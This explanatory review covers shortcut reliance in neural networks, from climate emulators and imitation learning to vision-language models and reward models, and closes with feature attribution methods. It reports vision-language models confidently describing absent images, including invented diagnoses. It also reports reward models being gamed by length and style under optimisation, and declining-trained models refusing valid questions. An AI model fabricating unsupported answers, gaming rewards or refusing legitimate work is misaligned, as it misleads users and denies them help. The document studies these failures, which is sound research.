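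In one of these simulations, liquid cloud accumulated near the tropical tropopause, where the air is far too cold for it. The cloud from each step became an input to the next, and the network had not learned to remove it because the training data contained no such cloud. The team changed the network to predict only total cloud water, and used a formula based on temperature to divide it into liquid and ice. They also added a rule that deleted clouds above the tropopause. With both changes, the temperature error stayed near 2 degrees and simulations ran for five years, the longest that the computing time allowed.

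By 2025, stable simulations no longer depended on one network design. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025), a study based on a public competition, found that diverse designs could produce stable simulations at low resolution. Adding inputs, including information about earlier storms, could reduce drift in one design but make another completely unstable.

In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) ran a network for cloud and rain formation for ten simulated years in the climate model ICON. They found that offline accuracy predicted stability poorly. Increasing the training set from 200,000 to 20 million examples raised R² only from 0.67 to 0.74, but lengthened the simulation from five days to the full ten years. One network with an R² of 0.713 ran for two years, while another with a higher R², 0.722, ran for 1.3.

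When the team allowed the network to produce negative amounts of water, simulations crashed within days. Replacing negative amounts with zero extended the runs to several years. To keep the simulations stable for ten years, the team also had to keep the predicted rates of change within the range seen in training. This second limit gives a network some of the protection that a random forest has by design. The corrections typically affected fewer than 0.1% of grid points at each step, so the errors that caused the crashes would barely change an average over all points.

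Although the simulation with the network is stable, its climate is not yet more accurate than the one produced by ICON's conventional formula. After tuning, the two versions matched observations equally well in January, but the network's version was clearly worse in July. Sarauer and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data covered only twelve days in the northern winter.

### The driver that waits for the brake light

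A network can also learn to act by copying an expert. In the simplest method, behavioural cloning, it learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert could observe at that moment. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When the network drives, it doesn't brake for a pedestrian because the light is off, and the light stays off because the network doesn't brake.

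The light is an effect of braking, just as humidity near the tropopause is an effect of rain. But unlike in the humidity loop, if each action repeats the last one, r = 1 and a mistake neither grows nor dies out. Such a rule can still score very well offline. If a driver switches between braking and not braking once every 50 video frames, on average, repeating the previous action is correct 98% of the time, and all the errors fall on the frames where the driver reacts to something.

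de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks, driving a weak car up a hill and making a one-legged robot hop, and on three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations in two versions. One version included the previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. The other replaced it with random noise or left the original game screen unchanged.

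All the networks predicted the expert's actions on held-out examples almost perfectly. When they had to act for themselves, those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In the game Pong, the networks that received the previous action had a lower held-out loss than the others but scored fewer points.

The paper also cites an experiment with a car in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one that did not, but it drove only 54% as far and had almost twice as many collisions. The number of collisions varied widely, so that increase is less certain than the general pattern of better prediction but worse driving. Two other driving studies had also found this pattern.

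Correlations alone could not have identified the harmful input. In the hill-climbing task, the previous action carried 0.65 bits of information about the expert's next action. That was more than the car's position (0.38 bits) and slightly less than its speed (0.71 bits), which were the two real causes. de Haan and colleagues therefore trained the network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, then let it act using different subsets and favoured those that earned higher rewards. In the two control tasks, this identified the real causes within tens of attempts. The method requires inputs that separate causes from irrelevant information, and it worked less well when the team mixed the inputs together. It also requires a setting where a bad attempt does no harm.

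### Robots and drones

A recent drone experiment shows the same failure without an artificially added clue. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a network on about 5.5 million frames of expert flight through simulated forests. Its inputs included camera images, the goal and the last command sent to the drone. The network's typical error on held-out expert flights was 0.02 metres per second, but it failed all 60 missions when it flew the drone itself.

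Lee then replaced one input at a time with its value from another moment. Replacing the last command changed the network's output by 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the image or the goal changed it by only 0.01. The expert's commands changed so little from one moment to the next that repeating the last one was nearly always right. In flight, however, repeating the last command did not correct the drone's drift. When Lee removed the last command from the inputs, the network copied the drone's measured velocity instead.

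Further training on situations that the network's own commands had led to, with the correct commands supplied by an expert program, raised the success rate to 21.1%. More rounds of this training did not raise it further, and the networks still copied the last command on expert flights. Adding a separate safety program, which stored the obstacles detected in the previous 15 seconds and overrode dangerous commands, raised success to 52.2% and reduced crashes from 72.2% to 22.2% of missions. However, the share of missions that ran out of time rose from 2.8% to 23.3%. Like the limits in climate models, the safety program reduced the harm caused by the network's dependence on one input but did not remove that dependence. Lee tested the system only in simulation.

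Irrelevant inputs can mislead a robot even when its actions do not affect them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, trained a simulated two-armed robot to pass a red cube from one arm to the other while six other cubes lay in fixed positions. The robot succeeded in 89% of attempts, but removing the other cubes, an ordinary distribution shift, cut this to 23%. Trying out subsets of the image features, as de Haan and colleagues had done, raised the success rate to 82%. Training instead with varied numbers of extra cubes raised it to 91%, but only when the training scenes were similar enough to the test scenes.

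Sometimes the better remedy is to add an input. *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025) describes robots that learned from demonstrations to pull objects out of a crowded space. Robots without force sensors did not react to contact, so they more often kept pushing hard when little was moving. Force sensors made them gentler by giving them the contact information they should have used to choose their next action.

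## Dominant inputs in language and vision-language models

In the examples so far, the dominant input has been one measured quantity, such as floor area, or a small group of them, such as a spectrum. A language model receives text as thousands of numbers, few of which mean much alone. The dominant input may instead be a whole channel, such as the text of a question about an image, or a property spread over the text, such as the length of an answer.

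The definition of dominance also applies to a whole channel, such as the text or the image, if an analyst changes all its numbers together, as with the ten copies of the floor area. To test whether the text dominates, the analyst can swap the image and keep the question. If the answer hardly ever changes, the text dominates. A large effect of the text alone does not indicate a problem, because the answer should depend on the question.

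Length is harder to test because it is not stored in a separate field. Changing it means rewriting the answer, and a careless rewrite also changes the content.

### Describing missing images

Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked such models 200 questions about images without attaching any. The questions covered 20 categories, from X-rays to licence plates. The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the leading models of late 2025. On average, they described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When the prompt included a commonly used instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

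The descriptions were detailed and inconsistent. For the same missing tissue slide, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro gave an exact count of 98 people for a missing photograph of a crowd.

The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching an image. The model reported diseases more often than normal findings, and its most common answers included urgent conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma. The prompts stated that one image was attached, which made the error more likely. But software could send the same false message when an upload fails, and the model would then produce an extreme output, a confident diagnosis without evidence.

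### Solving a benchmark from the text

Asadi and colleagues then removed the images from six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Three were medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM) and three were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). Without the images, four models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

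These percentages overstate how informative the text is, because they include lucky guesses. On yes/no questions like those in VQA-RAD, a coin toss would score 50%, which is 71% of the accuracy of a model that scores 70%. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, and GPT-5.1 kept only 57% of its lead over random guessing. This is still a large share for questions meant to test the reading of microscope images.

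The team trained a small language model, which had 3 billion parameters and could not process images, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it ranked first, ahead of all the large vision-language models, and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. The base model was released about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have encountered the questions earlier. It must have learned patterns in how the questions and answer options were written. The held-out questions had the same patterns, so testing on them could not reveal the model's reliance on text.

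Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method can miss many of them. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when the prompt asked for a guess than when the image was simply absent. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subject categories, better in five and equally well in two. The researchers suggest that a model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it proceeds as if an image were there, and reasons more cautiously when told to guess. They did not examine the model's internals, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

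*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks. For 46% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image. Many of these answers could be luck, because five models had a chance to guess each one. At least one model was right on 61% of multiple-choice questions and 86% of yes/no questions, but five random guessers would have reached 70% and 97%. At least one model was also right on 17.5% of the remaining questions, which are the clearest evidence that models can answer without the image because they were open-ended and hard to guess.

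### Whether a model ignores an image it has

A model may still use its images even if a benchmark can be solved from text alone. Similarly, the room count predicts every price in the town, but model A does not use it. The small X-ray model shows that the answers to ReXVQA can be predicted from the text, but it does not show how a model with access to the X-rays reaches its answers. Asadi and colleagues make the same distinction and do not claim that models never use images.

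The researchers also removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. The table gives GPT-5.1's accuracy before and after.

| Benchmark | All questions, no image | All questions, with image | Remaining questions, with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
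| MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |

If GPT-5.1 had ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers, it would have scored zero on the remaining questions. Its 67.1% on MMMU-Pro is therefore strong evidence that it used the images. Its 15.4% on MicroVQA is below random guessing, but that doesn't prove it ignored the images, because removing the questions that models had guessed correctly leaves a set that is unusually hard for them.

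Ahmed and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping each question and changing the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller open model, answered as if the image supported the question in 74% of cases when the image was blank, 38% when it was a wrong image of a similar kind, such as another patient's X-ray, and 24% when it came from an unrelated field. The responses clearly depended on the image, but the model often failed to detect that it was the wrong one.

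A model might also use its images for some questions and ignore them for others. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this inside two open models while an image was present. They labelled a response a mirage if, without the image, the model gave the same answer in similar words, and genuine if it instead said it could not answer. To reduce the influence of wording, they rephrased each question four times and looked for pairs of oppositely labelled responses to the same image.

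They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from a network's internal values. On balanced test sets, where guessing scores 50%, probes of the main internal signal reached 72% for one model and 61% for the other. A classifier that read only the words of the responses reached 65% and 52%. Probes that used the change in internal values when the image was added reached 92% and 77%. Their higher accuracy is less surprising because the labels also came from comparing responses with and without the image.

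The labels are only a rough guide to whether a model used the image. A model may use an X-ray and still reach the answer that the text already suggested. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They propose that some mirages come from the text alone, while in others the model forms a false internal image, because mirages also occur where the text gives little help. Compared with a prompt that only asked for the answer, the question text multiplied one model's probability for the correct answer by about 3.3 on a geometric average on MMMU-Pro, but lowered it by about a third on VQA-RAD, where mirages were still common. If the proposal is right, removing clues from the text would prevent only some mirages.

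### Why training may not require the image

A model can ignore its images and still have a low training loss. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the correct answer. With the usual loss, −ln p(A), the lowest average loss for a model that uses both inputs is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and image are known. For a model that ignores the image, it is H(A | Q). Ahmed and colleagues use the difference between them as the cost of ignoring the image:

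H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side, called conditional mutual information, is the information that the image adds to the question. Suppose the answer to a yes/no question about X-rays is "no" in 95% of cases, and the image always determines the answer. A model that uses the image can reach a loss of 0. A model that ignores the image and always gives "no" a probability of 95% has a loss of 0.20, compared with 0.69 for one that gives both answers equal probability, so the text alone provides 71% of the possible improvement. If "no" is correct in 99% of cases, the loss without the image is only 0.06.

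A model that uses the image has a lower loss than one that ignores it, so the equation alone does not explain why training would fail to reach it. Ahmed and colleagues point to gradient starvation as the reason. The language part of the network is already extensively trained, so it can remove most of the error before the image part has learned much.

Ignoring images also lowers accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. In the test with five models, adding the image raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point on MedXpertQA-MM but by 77 points on questions about scanned documents. A model that ignored the documents would have a high loss, so the argument applies mainly to questions whose answers are predictable without the image.

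Ordinary training data contain no blank or mismatched images, so the training loss also does not constrain a model's answers about them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had received the image most likely to accompany the question. Image collections contain many pictures that someone found noteworthy, which could explain why the medical images that models invented so often showed disease.

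### Teaching a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues filled this gap in the training data. They first trained the part that passes image information to the language model, teaching it to match each question with its correct image. They then trained the language model itself on 3,000 questions, pairing each in turn with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of a similar kind and a wrong image from another field. They trained it to answer normally when given the correct image and to refuse when given any of the other three.

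The team applied this method to ten models, some several times with different random seeds, for a total of 15 training runs. On 1,000 held-out questions, the share of blank or wrong images that led to a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Another AI model judged the responses, and a comparison with human labels suggests it overestimated these rates.

The table shows the average over four runs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

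| Image | Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, of a similar kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Unnecessary refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images similar in kind to the correct ones, where the model has to examine the details to notice the mismatch. The rate of unnecessary refusals varied widely. In one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, the mirage rate fell to 2.9%, but the model refused 44.3% of valid questions and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

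In further experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training only on correct images raised the mirage rate from 45% to 96%. Adding blank images eliminated mirages on blank images but left the rate at 92% on both kinds of wrong image. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images left the overall rate at 77%. Training on all four kinds of image reduced it to 6%. Randomly chosen wrong images worked as well as carefully matched ones.

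The method also worked on MMStar, a benchmark outside the training data, where mirages fell from 38.0% to 5.2% and accuracy hardly changed. The experiments show a large reduction in unsupported answers, but weaker evidence that the model uses valid images better, because a model that refuses when the image is wrong may still rely mainly on the text in other cases.

### Length and formatting in reward models

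Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that scores answers. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where people preferred one answer in each pair. The loss is the same as in the logistic example of gradient starvation, except that the margin m is the preferred answer's score minus the other's.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier research finding that people preferred the longer answer 56–63% of the time in public collections of answer pairs. Length only weakly predicts preference, but reward models can turn this modest imbalance into a strong link between length and score.

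The RM-Bench benchmark measures how much reward models depend on style by having a language model rewrite answers in different styles. Each correct and incorrect answer comes in short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. The correct answer is more elaborate than the incorrect one in Easy pairs, matches its style in Normal pairs, and is less elaborate in Hard pairs. A reward model that followed style alone would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard, while one that ignored style would score about the same on both.

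Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model that scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. Its Hard score for general conversation was 29.9%, meaning it usually rated an elaborate wrong answer above a plainer correct one. The model also responded to more than style, since it scored 73.2% on conversation when the styles matched.

### Optimising against a flawed reward

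Such a weakness becomes more serious when developers train a language model to get high scores from a reward model. Suppose the reward model scores an answer by its quality plus 0.5 for every 100 words. A 300-word answer then gets only 0.5 more for length than a 200-word answer, and a moderate difference in quality can outweigh that. But a language model that learns to add 1,000 words gains 5 points without improving the answer. Training reinforces such gains, and can push length far beyond the range of lengths in which people compared answers.

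Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used several reward models to train language models on mathematics in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. The original language model solved 53.3% of the standard MATH problem set. After training with an ordinary reward model, it solved 50.1%, although it improved on an easier set. With InfoRM, a design meant to filter out irrelevant information, accuracy on MATH fell to 24.9%, and the predicted reward diverged sharply from the share of correct answers.

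Length may have contributed, but the ordinary reward models tended to give longer solutions lower scores, the reverse of the usual pattern. The team's own design, CausalRM, splits the network's internal representation into two parts, calculates the reward from only one, and trains the other to carry no information about people's preferences. The language model trained with CausalRM solved 56.1% of the MATH problems.

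To measure sensitivity to length, Yang and colleagues grouped solutions by length and calculated the standard deviation of the groups' average rewards. It was only 0.03 for CausalRM and much higher for the other models. Because the groups contain different solutions, however, some of the variation could reflect quality rather than length.

Planting a fixed phrase in the answers separates style from content more cleanly. The team added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. Assuming these additions were independent, the preferred answer was the one with the phrase in 94% of the training pairs where only one answer had it. In the test data, the phrase appeared in 30% of both kinds of answer, so it did not help identify the preferred one.

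The ordinary reward model's accuracy on test data from the same source fell from 70.6% to 59.2%, while CausalRM's fell from 72.3% to 70.6%. If the test phrases were also independent, 42% of the pairs had the phrase in only one answer. A model that always chose by the phrase in those pairs, and kept its usual accuracy in the rest, would score about 62%. The ordinary model scored slightly lower, so it lost at least as much accuracy as it would have by depending completely on the phrase.

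### Rewriting answers without changing their content

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, measured sensitivity by rewriting the preferred answer in each training pair. They used simple rules to remove formatting, repetition, unnecessary length or an overconfident tone, and discarded rewrites that changed too many words, or any numbers in mathematics and code. For each rewrite, they recorded how much the difference in scores, m, changed and whether the other answer now scored higher. For example, if removing the headings lowers m from 1.2 to −0.3, m has changed by 1.5 and the preference has flipped.

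The method repeatedly calculates this sensitivity during training and gives less weight to pairs where it is high. On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Accuracy on the Easy pairs hardly changed. Calculating the sensitivities only once, before training, lowered the smaller model's Hard accuracy to 38.5%. A pair's sensitivity changes as the model learns, so early measurements can reduce the weight of the wrong pairs.

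The rewrites were more useful for measuring sensitivity than as extra training examples. The average score over three benchmarks was 74.9% when the team used the rewrites only to set the weights. When the team also trained the model to prefer the rewritten answers, the average fell to 74.4% or 73.8%, depending on the strength of the extra training.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, used a model to lengthen answers while preserving their content, then to shorten the lengthened versions. Because both versions had been rewritten, the effect of length was easier to isolate. A reward model unaffected by length would choose each version about half the time, but an ordinary one chose the same length in about three quarters of cases. The team's method, CARP, adds a training signal based on how well another network can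 reconstruct the prompt from the answer. It brought the split to 48:52.

In a further test, the models chose between the lengthened answer and another long version that drifted off topic. The ordinary model chose the relevant answer 50.0% of the time, no better than chance, and CARP chose it 64.2% of the time.

The same paper compares CARP with RRM, which trains directly on additional pairs constructed to break the link between style and preference. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.9% with RRM and to 86.8% with CARP. RRM did better than CARP for a smaller model, but it reduced the larger model's accuracy on safety questions from 89.7% to 81.0%. Lu and colleagues had to adapt RRM to their training method, so the original version might perform differently.

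Wang and colleagues changed the weights of existing training pairs instead of adding new ones. They estimated how each of 74,508 pairs affected the model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard tests, then chose weights intended to raise the Hard score, accepting a lower Easy score. After retraining, accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy. In general conversation, the two scores became almost equal, at 65.9% and 65.5%, so style no longer gave either answer a clear advantage.

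The same weights worsened the model's performance on sensitive but legitimate requests that a language model should answer. Its accuracy on the Easy pairs of this kind fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The team traced much of the damage to a small class of training pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal in favor of a longer, helpful answer. Because the longer answers in these pairs were also the helpful ones, reducing the model's preference for length had also weakened its preference for helping.

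## Finding a dominant input with feature attribution

When model A values a small home at 3,228 thousand, its formula shows that the recorded area is responsible. For a large network, analysts often use feature attribution, which scores each input's contribution to a single prediction. Most methods are designed to produce scores that add up to the prediction, or to the difference between the prediction and the output for a baseline, a reference case such as the average home. If one input consistently gets nearly the whole total, it is probably dominant.

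### Four ways to divide a prediction

The simplest method, gradient times input, multiplies each input's value by its derivative:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The score estimates how much the output would decrease if the input fell to zero and the output's slope with respect to that input stayed constant.

Integrated gradients uses an average derivative instead. The analyst chooses a baseline b and moves the case in a straight line from b to its actual values x:

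scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line from b to x)

These scores add up to f(x) − f(b). Each score measures how much its input contributed to the change in output along that line.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. All inputs start at the baseline and switch to their actual values one at a time. An input's score is the change in output when it switches, averaged over every possible order. With two inputs there are two orders:

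score₁ = ½[f(x₁, b₂) − f(b₁, b₂)] + ½[f(x₁, x₂) − f(b₁, x₂)]

SHAP, the best-known version, usually averages over many baselines drawn from the data, so its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Calculating exact scores requires the output for every combination of switched and unswitched inputs, more than a billion for 30 inputs, so in practice software estimates them.

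Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards through the network. Each unit divides its relevance R among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ

Here aᵢ is the output of unit i in the earlier layer, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to unit j in the next. The rule estimates how much of the output arrived through each connection. Koenen and Wright (2024) note in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that this basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input in ReLU networks. Both methods have an implicit baseline of zero. The LRP-ε variant adds a small constant to the denominator for stability, and LRP-αβ weights positive and negative contributions differently.

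### Attributing the price of the mistyped home

Because of the clerk's error, the models received an area of 1,076 and four rooms. The baseline is the average home in the town, which has 125 square metres and five rooms, and all three models value it at 375. For linear models, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree because both multiply an input's weight by its difference from the baseline. Model A's score for area is 3 × (1,076 − 125) = 2,853. Each table cell gives the score for area and then the score for rooms.

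| Model | Prediction | Gradient times input, LRP (baseline zero) | Integrated gradients, Shapley (baseline average home) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,228 | 3,228; 0 | 2,853; 0 |
| B | 1,764 | 1,614; 150 | 1,426.5; −37.5 |
| C | 300 | 0; 300 | 0; −75 |

The scores correctly attribute the absurd prices from models A and B to the area. They also make area look dominant in B, with 97% of the total absolute score, although B depends equally on both inputs. Area scores so high because its value in this case is so extreme. A single case can also fail to reveal a dominant input. For the average home, model A's Shapley values are zero for both inputs because nothing differs from the baseline.

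Averaging the absolute scores over many cases solves both problems. With the average home as baseline, the mean absolute Shapley values for area and rooms over the town's seven sizes of home are 128.6 and 0 for A, 64.3 and 64.3 for B, and 0 and 128.6 for C. Koenen and Wright tested such summaries on simulated data with 20 inputs, only ten of which affected the outcome. Methods based on Shapley values most reliably distinguished the inputs that affected the outcome from those that didn't. Plain derivatives also did this well, but they were poor at measuring an input's contribution to a single prediction.

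Even a good summary of ordinary cases doesn't show how an input error will affect a model's prediction. A model that takes the lower of 3 × area and 75 × rooms has the same Shapley values as B for every home in the town, but only this model values the mistyped home correctly. For a home of 200 square metres with eight rooms, both models give each input 112.5. In B, switching each input adds 112.5 in either order. In the other model, the first input switched adds nothing and the second adds 225, so each input averages 112.5 over the two orders.

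### Flat regions, baselines and effects that cancel

Attribution methods can give an input no credit for its effect when the prediction has levelled off. In the earlier network, whose prediction levels off at 480 above 160 square metres, the derivative is zero for a home of 200 square metres, so gradient times input gives zero to both inputs. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, measured from the average home, give area 105, the whole difference between this home's prediction of 480 and the average home's 375. But if the baseline is a home of 180 square metres, these methods also give zero, because the prediction is 480 for both homes.

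The baseline can even change the sign of an input's score. For the mistyped home, model B's score for rooms is 150 when the baseline is zero and −37.5 when it is the average home. Both scores are correct, because four rooms add value compared with no rooms and subtract value compared with five. In an image where larger numbers mean brighter pixels, a baseline of zero is a black image. Integrated gradients then gives any black pixel a score of zero, however much the network depends on it, because the pixel equals its baseline.

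Koenen and Wright argue that attribution methods disagree mainly because of their baselines. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, they confirmed an earlier finding that popular methods often rank the inputs of the same case differently. They then trained networks on artificial data with 12 inputs whose true effects they knew, repeating each experiment 200 times. When they rescaled the inputs to have a mean of zero, which makes the zero baseline and the average baseline the same, most methods produced scores that closely followed the true effects. Without rescaling, methods with a fixed zero baseline became less accurate, especially for curved effects. Plain derivatives and LRP-αβ did poorly with or without rescaling. The simulated inputs were independent and did not interact, so these results may not extend to data like the town's, where inputs rise and fall together.

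*Explainability in machine learning*, a post by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes a test of how correlated inputs affect feature attribution. They generated artificial data sets with 50,000 cases and 50 inputs, where the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. They then fitted four kinds of model, including a neural network, and compared the importance rankings from SHAP and three other methods with the true weights. The rankings were almost perfect when the inputs were independent. With correlated inputs, the median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and agreement was negative in some of the 500 repetitions. The typical correlation between two inputs was only about 0.2.

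Some of that disagreement may not come from errors in the explanations, because a fitted model may use a correlated substitute for an input that generated the data. An explanation that attributed model C's predictions entirely to rooms would count as wrong by this standard, even though it would describe C perfectly.

A version called conditional SHAP accounts for correlations by measuring how much can be inferred about the prediction from each input. In the town, the prediction can be inferred fully from either input, so conditional SHAP divides the credit equally between them in all three models, even though A doesn't use one of them. The usual version identifies A's dominant input correctly, but only by running the model on impossible combinations of inputs.

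Effects that cancel are another source of error. In *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a unit that estimates the risk of a heart attack:

output = ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂)

The input x₁ is 1 if the patient has chest pain, and x₂ is 1 if breathing makes the pain worse, which suggests a cause outside the heart. When both are 1, the output is zero and a small change to either input doesn't change it, so gradient times input gives both inputs a score of zero. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also gives both a score of zero, because x₂ outweighs x₁ along the whole line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values are 0.45 for x₁ and −0.45 for x₂. The paper's own method, CAFE, tracks positive and negative effects separately through the network and gives scores of 0.9 and −0.9.

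Dejl and colleagues report that gradient-based methods neglect conflicts in an average of 49% of the neurons in the feedforward networks they analysed. This figure does not measure how often the final ranking of the inputs is wrong. But when another input offsets a dominant one, these methods can make both look irrelevant.

### A cue that is missing from the test case

A network may make a mistake because its dominant input is absent. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the training pictures that contained sheep. The network learned to depend on the square and often classified sheep without it as cows. For one of these misclassified pictures, Grad-CAM, a common method that highlights the image regions behind a class score, mainly highlighted the sheep. A reader could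 easily take this as evidence that the network was using the right part of the image.

They therefore looked for the cause in the training data. For each training picture, they calculated how the weights would have to change to reduce the network's error on it, and compared this with the change that would reduce the error on the test picture. The closer the directions of the two changes, the more the training picture supports the correct answer for the test picture. They then took the derivative of this similarity with respect to the training picture's pixels to map which regions affected it. The most influential training pictures showed sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square.

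In a larger experiment, Bacha and George added a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the training pictures of dogs, in 17 steps. As the share grew, networks classified more ships with the patch as dogs, and more of the most important pixels in the training pictures fell inside the patch. The maps therefore reflected the networks' growing dependence on the patch. However, the test ships had the patch, so the evidence that the maps can find a missing cue comes only from the sheep.

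### Suppressor variables

Some inputs contain no information about the outcome but help a model to use another input. Statisticians call them suppressor variables. Suppose the clerk in the town records a total area that includes the balcony, buyers pay only for living space, and the size of the balcony is unrelated to either the living space or the price. The balcony area alone is useless for predicting the price, but a model that also receives the total area needs it:

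price = 3 × total area − 3 × balcony area

Suppose the average home has 125 square metres of living space and a 10-square-metre balcony. A home with 100 square metres of living space and a 20-square-metre balcony is worth 300. Compared with the average home, its Shapley values are −45 for total area and −30 for balcony area. Balcony area accounts for 40% of the total attribution, although balcony size and price are unrelated.

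*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) treats such scores as errors. It defines an important input as one that is statistically linked to the outcome, and by that definition many popular attribution methods performed poorly on its artificial data. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for the scores in a two-input linear example to determine which methods assign importance to a pure suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that people may act on these scores by changing an input that has no effect on the real-world outcome.

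The balcony's score is still useful to someone who wants to know what could make the model fail. If the clerk types 200 instead of 20, the model predicts a price of −240. The score correctly shows that the output depends on the balcony, but not why, so an analyst can't tell from the score alone whether an input is a shortcut, a legitimate predictor or a suppressor.

### From a watermark to controlled tests

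The best-known success of feature attribution came in 2019, when Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that distinguished pictures of horses from pictures of cars. LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared more often in one class than in the other. The discovery encouraged researchers to use attribution to search for shortcuts, but one case can't establish how often a map would highlight a watermark that the network doesn't use.

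In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), Shah, Jain and Netrapalli tested the assumption that a network depends most on the pixels with the largest derivatives. They ranked the pixels of every picture by the size of their derivatives, then trained some new networks on pictures that kept only the top-ranked pixels and others on pictures that kept only the bottom-ranked ones. If the assumption holds, the networks that see the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate. The assumption held for small feedforward networks trained on photographs of house numbers, but it could fail badly for other ordinary networks. It held reasonably well for networks trained to resist adversarial attacks.

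Retrained networks may use different pixels from the original, so the team also built a data set, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each picture determined its class. Each picture had two blocks, one above the other. One block contained a handwritten digit that determined the class, and the other contained a fixed pattern with no information. The digit was in the top block in some pictures and the bottom block in others. In ordinary networks, the derivatives were large in both blocks. The researchers call this feature leakage, because the maps also highlight places where the digit appears in other pictures. They proved that it occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data. A large derivative in the uninformative block may still measure sensitivity correctly, since a stroke drawn there could resemble part of a digit, but it is a poor guide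 to what determined the prediction for that picture.

Practitioners usually don't know which shortcut to look for, which makes the problem harder. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They counted a network as dependent on the added signal if putting it in a picture of another class changed the prediction to the class it was trained with more than 85% of the time. In the comparison networks, this happened less than 10% of the time.

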